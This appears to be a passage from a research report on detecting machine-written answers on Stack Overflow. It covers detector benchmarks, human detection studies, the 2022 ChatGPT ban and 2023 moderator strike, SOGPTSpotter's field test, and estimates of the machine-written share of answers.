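*Droid* and *AICD Bench* leave out most of the code that a forum reader sees. Their filters removed every sample with fewer than six lines and any code that a parser could not process. They would have removed the invented answer about duplicate names, which has one line of code and a comment. The median sample in *AICD Bench* has nearly 40 lines.

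Short code would probably lower the scores further. When Chauhan and Nur let their classifier read only the first 64 tokens of each sample instead of 512, its macro-F1 on familiar code fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The loss is small, but this was the easiest setting, and many snippets are shorter than 64 tokens. The human code that the classifier wrongly flagged includes a two-line function that sorts a list and returns half of it, which could easily be a Stack Overflow answer.

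The benchmarks also contain hardly any explanation around the code. Some SemEval test samples mix code with ordinary text, and Chauhan and Nur classed a third of the test as mixed content with no identifiable language, but that text is mostly stray material rather than answers to questions. These results therefore cannot show whether detection from an answer's prose would hold up better than detection from its code when the generator or site changes. The nearest evidence is a test by Ma and colleagues, in which SOGPTSpotter lost only a few points on three other Stack Exchange sites, but those sites resemble Stack Overflow far more than a contest program resembles a research script.

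The benchmarks also lack recent generators. The newest in *AICD Bench* date from mid-2025, and the newest in *CodeMirage* from early 2025. *AICD Bench* includes no Claude model, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. None of its scores apply directly to the models people were using in late 2026. The drop on unseen generators in *CodeMirage* is a rough guide to how much detection worsens when a new model appears, provided the domain stays the same.

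Forum snippets are a new domain for a detector trained on contest or GitHub code, and a change of domain hurt detection most in these tests. Training on forum answers avoids that problem, and resetting the cut-off on recent answers could recover some of the performance lost to a new generator. But recent answers that are certainly human are hard to obtain, and setting the cut-off on older posts assumes that people still write the same way.

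## Readers, moderators and detection in use on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, readers and moderators do most of the detecting. They use many of the same cues that classifiers measure, but they can also see who posted an answer, when, and what that person wrote before.

### Choosing between two answers

Kabir and colleagues tested 12 programmers: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. All had three to eight years of programming experience, and four had never used ChatGPT. For each Stack Overflow question, participants saw the accepted human answer and one from GPT-3.5, in random order and with the same fonts and code formatting. They rated both answers and guessed which one ChatGPT had written. They could run the code and search the web, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and rated answers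 to about five questions, for a total of 56 rated pairs.

The participants picked out the machine answer 80.75 percent of the time. No whole number of correct choices out of 56 pairs gives that percentage, so it is probably an average of the participants' individual scores. The true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 89 percent even if the 56 judgements were independent, which they were not, since they came from 12 people and eight questions.

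| Cue that participants named | Participants (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Casual or formal language | 10 |
| Length | 7 |
| Writing style, such as good grammar or a fixed structure | 6 |
| Unexpected or impossible errors | 5 |
| Tricks and insights that come from experience | 5 |
| "High entropy generation" | 1 |

Errors can help readers identify a language-model answer only if the readers notice them. The participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time, and familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had convinced them. Participants preferred the ChatGPT answer in 35 percent of pairs, and 77 percent of those answers were wrong.

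### Judging one answer at a time

A moderator's task is harder than this test. The participants knew that exactly one of the two answers came from a machine, so they only had to decide which looked more like ChatGPT's work. The human answer also showed them how much explanation the question needed. Someone judging a single answer, which may have been written by a person, has to decide how suspicious it must look before calling it machine-written.

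The chance of picking the machine answer from a random pair is the AUROC, so these readers had an AUROC of about 0.81. If a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, with the same spread but different averages, the averages would be about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A reader who judged single answers with a cut-off halfway between the averages would then be right about 73 percent of the time, which is close to the 68 percent that developers scored on single Stack Overflow answers in the 2023 preprint by Wang and colleagues.

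A moderator would need a stricter cut-off. Under the same assumptions, a reader who wrongly flagged only 5 percent of human answers would catch about a third of the machine-written ones. If one answer in twenty were machine-written, about 26 percent of that reader's flags would be correct.

Practice can make people much better at recognising machine-written text. In 2025 Russell and colleagues hired annotators to sort 300 non-fiction English articles into human and machine-written ones. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing tasks was wrong on only one article. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* uses the properties those annotators described to examine code comments that detectors had flagged. It has no record of who or what wrote the comments, so it cannot show whether readers recognise machine-written ones.

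A forum answer gives a reader far less evidence than an article does, and a moderator rarely has four colleagues voting on each post. Both tests of how well readers detect generated programming answers used GPT-3.5 and included people with little experience of its output. They probably underestimate how well a practised moderator could detect GPT-3.5's text, but they are weak evidence about newer models.

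### The ban of December 2022

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after its release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the moderators who were present that weekend called the rule temporary because they did not think they had the right to impose a permanent one. They consulted the company before imposing the ban, which they hoped would keep the site working while everyone discussed what to do.

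The moderators' main argument was that ChatGPT's answers took less effort to produce than to check. Anyone could generate one in seconds. The answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and finding the mistake often took a careful read by someone who knew the subject well. People posted thousands of them, more than the volunteers could check, so the moderators decided to act against users instead of examining each post on its merits.

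Under the rule, moderators can sanction someone for using a model even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable. A moderator can justify deleting a wrong answer by pointing to the mistake, but needs evidence of how the person wrote it to suspend them for using ChatGPT.

The ban forbids using a model to reword one's own answer as well as pasting in a generated one, so many answers that mix human and model writing break the rule. The only exemption is the text on a user's own profile. A contributor who asks a model to correct the English in a sound answer breaks the same rule as one who pastes in a whole generated answer, but is much harder to identify.

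The ban may also have changed how people write. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that Stack Overflow users wrote answers differently after the ban. Some of that change could come from the removal of machine answers, and some from people avoiding a style that might look machine-written.

### How moderators recognised machine answers

Automated detectors seem to have played a small part in removals on Stack Overflow. A moderator there, user162327, wrote that no automated detector had been a primary factor in removals, and that for most or all moderators it had been no factor at all. The moderator also wrote that it was obvious from about the second week that the tools were unreliable.

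People identified suspected ChatGPT answers by their style, the poster's history, the timing of answers and leftover phrases, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date. In the comments collected in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), one user wrote that some readers felt they could identify unedited ChatGPT output at a very high rate. Another relied heavily on a poster's history once an answer looked suspicious.

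A poster's history is useful because weak evidence accumulates across answers. Suppose that a cue appears in 60 percent of machine answers and 15 percent of human ones (invented numbers), and that one poster in twenty uses a model for every answer. One answer with the cue raises the chance that its poster uses a model from 5 percent to 17 percent. Three such answers raise it to 77 percent, and five raise it to 98 percent.

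That calculation treats each answer as independent evidence, which it rarely is. Someone who always writes formal, tidy paragraphs will show the cue in all five answers, so the fifth adds almost nothing to the first. A change in style is better evidence. If a contributor wrote terse answers with typos for years and switched to numbered steps and closing summaries in December 2022, the earlier answers show how that person writes. New accounts have no earlier answers to compare.

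### The company's case about false accusations

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to disregard detectors and to stop suspending people for machine-written content. Stack Exchange (2023) published the instruction two months later. Moderators could no longer use intuition, answer timing or similar structure across a user's answers as evidence. The company would accept only a voluntary admission by the author, but it counted obvious leftovers from ChatGPT, such as its cutoff date, as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many bad answers, as long as the stated reason was quality.

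The company gave several kinds of evidence, the first from tests of detection software. It ran detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, so every flag was an error, and they flagged 32 percent of the posts. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced the error rate to 12 percent, while accepting a flag from either raised it to about 50 percent.

The company then misread the survey, saying in its instruction that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human. The survey had found that about half of human posts would be flagged. The share of wrong flags would be higher than half, so the company understated its case against the detectors. Even if two agreeing detectors caught every machine answer, only about 18 percent of their flags would be correct on a site where 2.5 percent of answers were machine-written.

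A later check, which Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, described in *GPT on the platform* in June 2023, gave similar results. Staff ran a detector hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 500 answers of at least 400 characters from before ChatGPT's release. It wrongly flagged about 18 percent of them at a threshold of 0.50 and 5 percent at 0.97. The company wanted fewer than 2 percent and reached that only at 0.9975. At that threshold, the detector flagged too few answers for a reliable estimate and might have missed most machine text.

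The company also compared suspensions with participation by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their activity would predict. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. The company blamed detectors' known tendency to misclassify second-language writers. One commenter pointed out that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. The published ratios cannot separate the two explanations, but flag rates by country on answers posted before ChatGPT's release could have.

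### The argument from suspensions

Beaudette's most ambitious argument relied on suspension rates instead of detectors. Among people who posted three or more answers in a week, the share moderators suspended within the following three weeks rose from about 0.4 percent before the ban to 6.6 percent after it. If each of the people suspended after the ban had posted exactly three machine answers, the site would have received at least 330 such answers a week.

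The company's own estimate was far lower, at 70 to 100 machine answers a week by June 2023. The site saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so someone who writes an answer there usually leaves several drafts, while someone who pastes one in leaves few. Many people also paste answers they wrote elsewhere, so the company could not use drafts to identify individual machine answers. Instead it estimated the total from the ratio between answers with many drafts and answers with few. Philippe concluded that many of the suspended people had probably written their own answers.

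The gap depends heavily on the assumption that each suspended person posted three machine answers. The figure of 330 implies about 110 suspended people a week, and moderators were allowed to suspend for a first offence. If each person had posted only one machine answer, the total would be 110, close to the company's estimate. Machine answers from people who posted less often would widen the gap again. The figures are a good reason to suspect false accusations, but they don't show how many there were.

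The draft estimate could also be too low. Someone who pastes in an answer and then edits it on the site leaves drafts like anyone else. As suspensions became common, more people had a reason to edit pasted answers there, and the estimate would have fallen even if use of ChatGPT had not. Philippe acknowledged that a change in behaviour could hide machine answers but thought the evidence for it was weak.

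The number of frequent answerers had also fallen 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, which the company linked to the suspensions. It found a weekly decline of 2.4 percent, close to the 2.2 percent it calculated the suspensions alone would cause. This suggests a link, but the calculation assumed that suspensions affected regular and occasional contributors equally, and other causes could produce a similar decline.

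The company's central premise was that people cannot tell machine answers from human ones accurately enough for moderation. But most of its direct measurements tested detection software, which user162327 said moderators hardly used. The company replied that users had trained their instincts on detectors' verdicts. Neither the private instruction nor the June post reports a test in which moderators judged answers of known origin. The company could have run one fairly easily by mixing old answers with new ones from ChatGPT.

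Support staff could not resolve many appeals because nothing in the record showed whether the moderator had been right. Beaudette wrote that this had been practically unknown for other kinds of suspension. Such appeals are a serious problem for any rule about authorship, even if most accusations are true.

### The strike and the settlement

Moderators objected to both the instruction and its secrecy. The company published a shorter version the next day, but user162327 wrote that the private rules went further and barred moderators from removing answers for being machine-written except in very narrow circumstances. On a sister site for system administrators, *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* interpreted the new rule as allowing such posts if they met the ordinary quality standards. The ban therefore formally remained, but moderators could seldom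 enforce it.

By June 2023, moderators were on strike. They argued in a statement that machine-generated content presented as users' own would eventually "drive the value of the sites to zero", according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023).

One commenter on the published instruction asked why machine text needed so much more proof than spam, which moderators also recognise by rules of thumb. Moderators do make many decisions without certainty, but a second moderator can confirm that a post is spam by seeing the advertisement in it. Two moderators who agree that an answer sounds like ChatGPT may both be mistaking a person's formal writing for machine text.

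The company and representatives of the strikers negotiated a settlement. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the company agreed to let moderators remove machine-written posts again. By late July 2023 the company had replaced the private instruction with an interim policy. A commenter on the old text described progress towards agreeing on ways for people to identify such posts.

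Stack Overflow's policy text of 29 July 2026 still prohibited all use of generative AI in posts, and the ban was no longer labelled temporary. Other sites in the network make their own rules, but where they allow machine-written text, posters must credit it as someone else's work.

The company has created separate places for machine answers. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial, on sites that volunteered, that hides model-written drafts until members have checked and edited them. In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) announced a test version of an exchange for coding agents. Readers in both places know where an answer came from, so detection matters mainly on the original site, where a poster who uses a model has to conceal it.

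### SOGPTSpotter on live answers

Ma and colleagues ran their detector, which compares each answer with a model-written reference, on 50,000 random Stack Overflow answers from 30 November 2022 to 30 April 2024. It flagged 146. They chose 50 of these for review, of which 38 contained code and 42 were longer than 50 tokens.

For each one, they submitted an edit that deleted the whole answer and left a comment saying that the content was AI-generated and might be misleading. Trusted contributors accepted 47 of the edits, which took those posts down, and rejected three. Two of the answers they kept had fewer than 30 tokens, including one that suggested clearing the cache in Android Studio, a tool for building apps. The third had a long piece of code and little explanation.

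The 94 percent acceptance rate may not equal the detector's precision, because the reviewers did not judge authorship independently. Each edit included the claim that a model had written the answer. Reviewers may have trusted the claim, disliked the answer, or noticed the same formal style that had set off the detector. If both the reviewers and the detector mistake formal human writing for a model's, the wrongly flagged answers still count as accepted edits.

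A control group of edits making the same claim about answers written before 2022 would have helped. The 94 percent would be good evidence if reviewers had rejected nearly all of the control edits, but would mean very little if they had accepted half. Such a test should use a mock review queue, because these edits remove real people's work from the site.

The sample is also small, and Ma and colleagues don't say how they chose the 50 answers from the 146 flagged. If they chose at random, reviewers would probably have accepted between 84 and 98 percent of all 146.

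Recall is unknown, because nobody checked the other 49,854 answers. If 1 percent of the 50,000 answers were machine-written, the 146 flagged answers could include at most 29 percent of those 500. If the share was 2.5 percent, recall was at most 12 percent. The detector could have found nearly all the machine-written answers only if the share was about 0.3 percent or less.

### What the laboratory error rate predicts

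The table shows what SOGPTSpotter's laboratory rates, 1.3 percent for false positives and 96.7 percent for recall, would produce on 50,000 answers.

| Machine-written share | Machine answers flagged | Human answers flagged | All flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 145 | 665 | 810 | 18% |
| 1% | 483 | 660 | 1,143 | 42% |
| 2.5% | 1,208 | 650 | 1,858 | 65% |
| 10% | 4,833 | 600 | 5,433 | 89% |

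In every row, human answers alone would produce at least 600 flags, but the actual total was 146. Chance in the laboratory test doesn't explain the difference, because even the lowest plausible false positive rate from that test, 0.7 percent, would produce about 350 false flags. If all 146 flags were wrong, the false positive rate in the field would still be only about 0.3 percent.

The lower rate is good for the people whose answers the tool scored, but the laboratory recall probably did not carry over either. The tool may have flagged fewer answers for two reasons. Ordinary human answers may be rougher than the accepted answers in the laboratory sample, and so less like a polished reference, which would reduce false alarms. The references also came from GPT-4 Turbo, while many machine answers from 2023 would have come from GPT-3.5, so the detector would miss more of them. The field study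 cannot show how much each contributed.

The same detector's flags are right 42 percent of the time when models write 1 percent of answers and 89 percent when they write 10 percent, so a moderator needs an estimate of that share to judge how reliable a flag is.

### Estimates of the machine-written share

A detector's flags can give an estimate of the base rate if its error rates are known. The flags come partly from machine answers and partly from human ones, so

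share = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Applying SOGPTSpotter's laboratory rates to the field result gives an estimated share of (0.29 − 1.33) ÷ (96.67 − 1.33), or about −1 percent. A share cannot be negative, which is another sign that those rates do not apply to live answers.

If the reviewers were right, about 6 percent of the flags were false, and the false positive rate was about 0.02 percent. The estimated share of machine answers would then depend almost entirely on recall. It would be 0.3 percent if the detector caught 97 percent of machine answers, 0.9 percent if it caught 30 percent and 2.7 percent if it caught 10 percent.

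The company's draft counts cover part of the same period and don't depend on writing style, since they measure how people enter text. Other researchers have measured change over time without trying to estimate the share of answers written by language models.

| Source | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe | Stack Overflow, early 2023 | Saved drafts | About 2.5% of answers, or 700 a week |
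| Philippe | Stack Overflow, June 2023 | Saved drafts | 70 to 100 answers a week |
| Ma and colleagues | Stack Overflow, November 2022 to April 2024 | Detector flags | 0.3% flagged, recall unknown |

The drop from 700 answers a week to fewer than 100 may reflect the ban, fading curiosity about ChatGPT, or posters learning to edit its answers. The first two would reduce the number of machine answers, while editing would only make them harder to detect.

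*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) compares users' answers with GPT-3.5's answers to 54,575 Stack Overflow questions and measures their similarity week by week. It treats greater similarity as consistent with AI assistance, not as proof of it. Good answers to the same question resemble each other even without AI, and answer length affects similarity scores, so the method cannot estimate the share of AI-assisted answers without further evidence. It can show whether similarity to the model's answers is rising more for some groups of users than for others.

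*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) avoids the cut-off by averaging a detector's scores over whole communities. It compares how these averages changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in different groups of communities, which cancels errors that stay constant over time. On 274,411 posts, the machine-written share appeared to grow 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities for factual help than in the comparison communities. The researchers say they cannot give the share itself, because that would require their sample of machine text to represent all the machine text on Reddit. Their detector also only partially separated human from machine text in comments, which are closer to forum answers than full posts are.

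### After the collapse in questions

All the Stack Overflow shares in the table date from before May 2024, and the site has since lost nearly all its new questions. Monthly counts from the site's public database, reported in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), fell from a peak of about 207,000 questions in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026. The 1,072 questions asked in June 2026 were the fewest in any full month since the private test of July 2008. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* reports a similar count for July 2026, 1,346, from the site's API.

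The old weekly totals are a poor guide now that the site gets so few questions. At July's rate of about 300 questions a week, 70 to 100 machine answers would amount to one for every three or four new questions. In June 2023 the same number was a tiny fraction of the site's answers. The old percentage is no safer to use, because the people who still post may behave quite differently.

The mix of questions has also changed. Han and colleagues found that intermediate questions about Python fell from about 53 percent of the total to 35 percent in three years, while basic ones almost disappeared. In October 2026 Stack Overflow said that 64 percent of respondents to its developer survey visited the site less often for simple questions, and that developers also came to check answers from AI, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). An asker who has already consulted a model has little use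 for the same model's answer. But if the asker pastes the model's code into the question, someone who corrects one line of it will post an answer made mostly of machine-written code.

The small number of answers also makes a new estimate imprecise. Suppose the site now receives 1,300 answers a month, one for each question. If 2.5 percent of them, about 33, were machine-written, a monthly estimate would have a range of about 1.7 to 3.4 percent even with a perfect detector. Collecting a random sample as large as the one Ma and colleagues used would take more than three years.

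At SOGPTSpotter's laboratory false positive rate, 1,300 answers a month would produce about 17 false flags, few enough for volunteers to read each one carefully and check the poster's history. Finding volunteers who know the subject is harder. Huxiu describes a July 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. High-reputation users had been leaving faster since 2022, until their departure rate approached that of low-reputation users. These experienced users are the most likely to notice an invented function or a fix that could never work.
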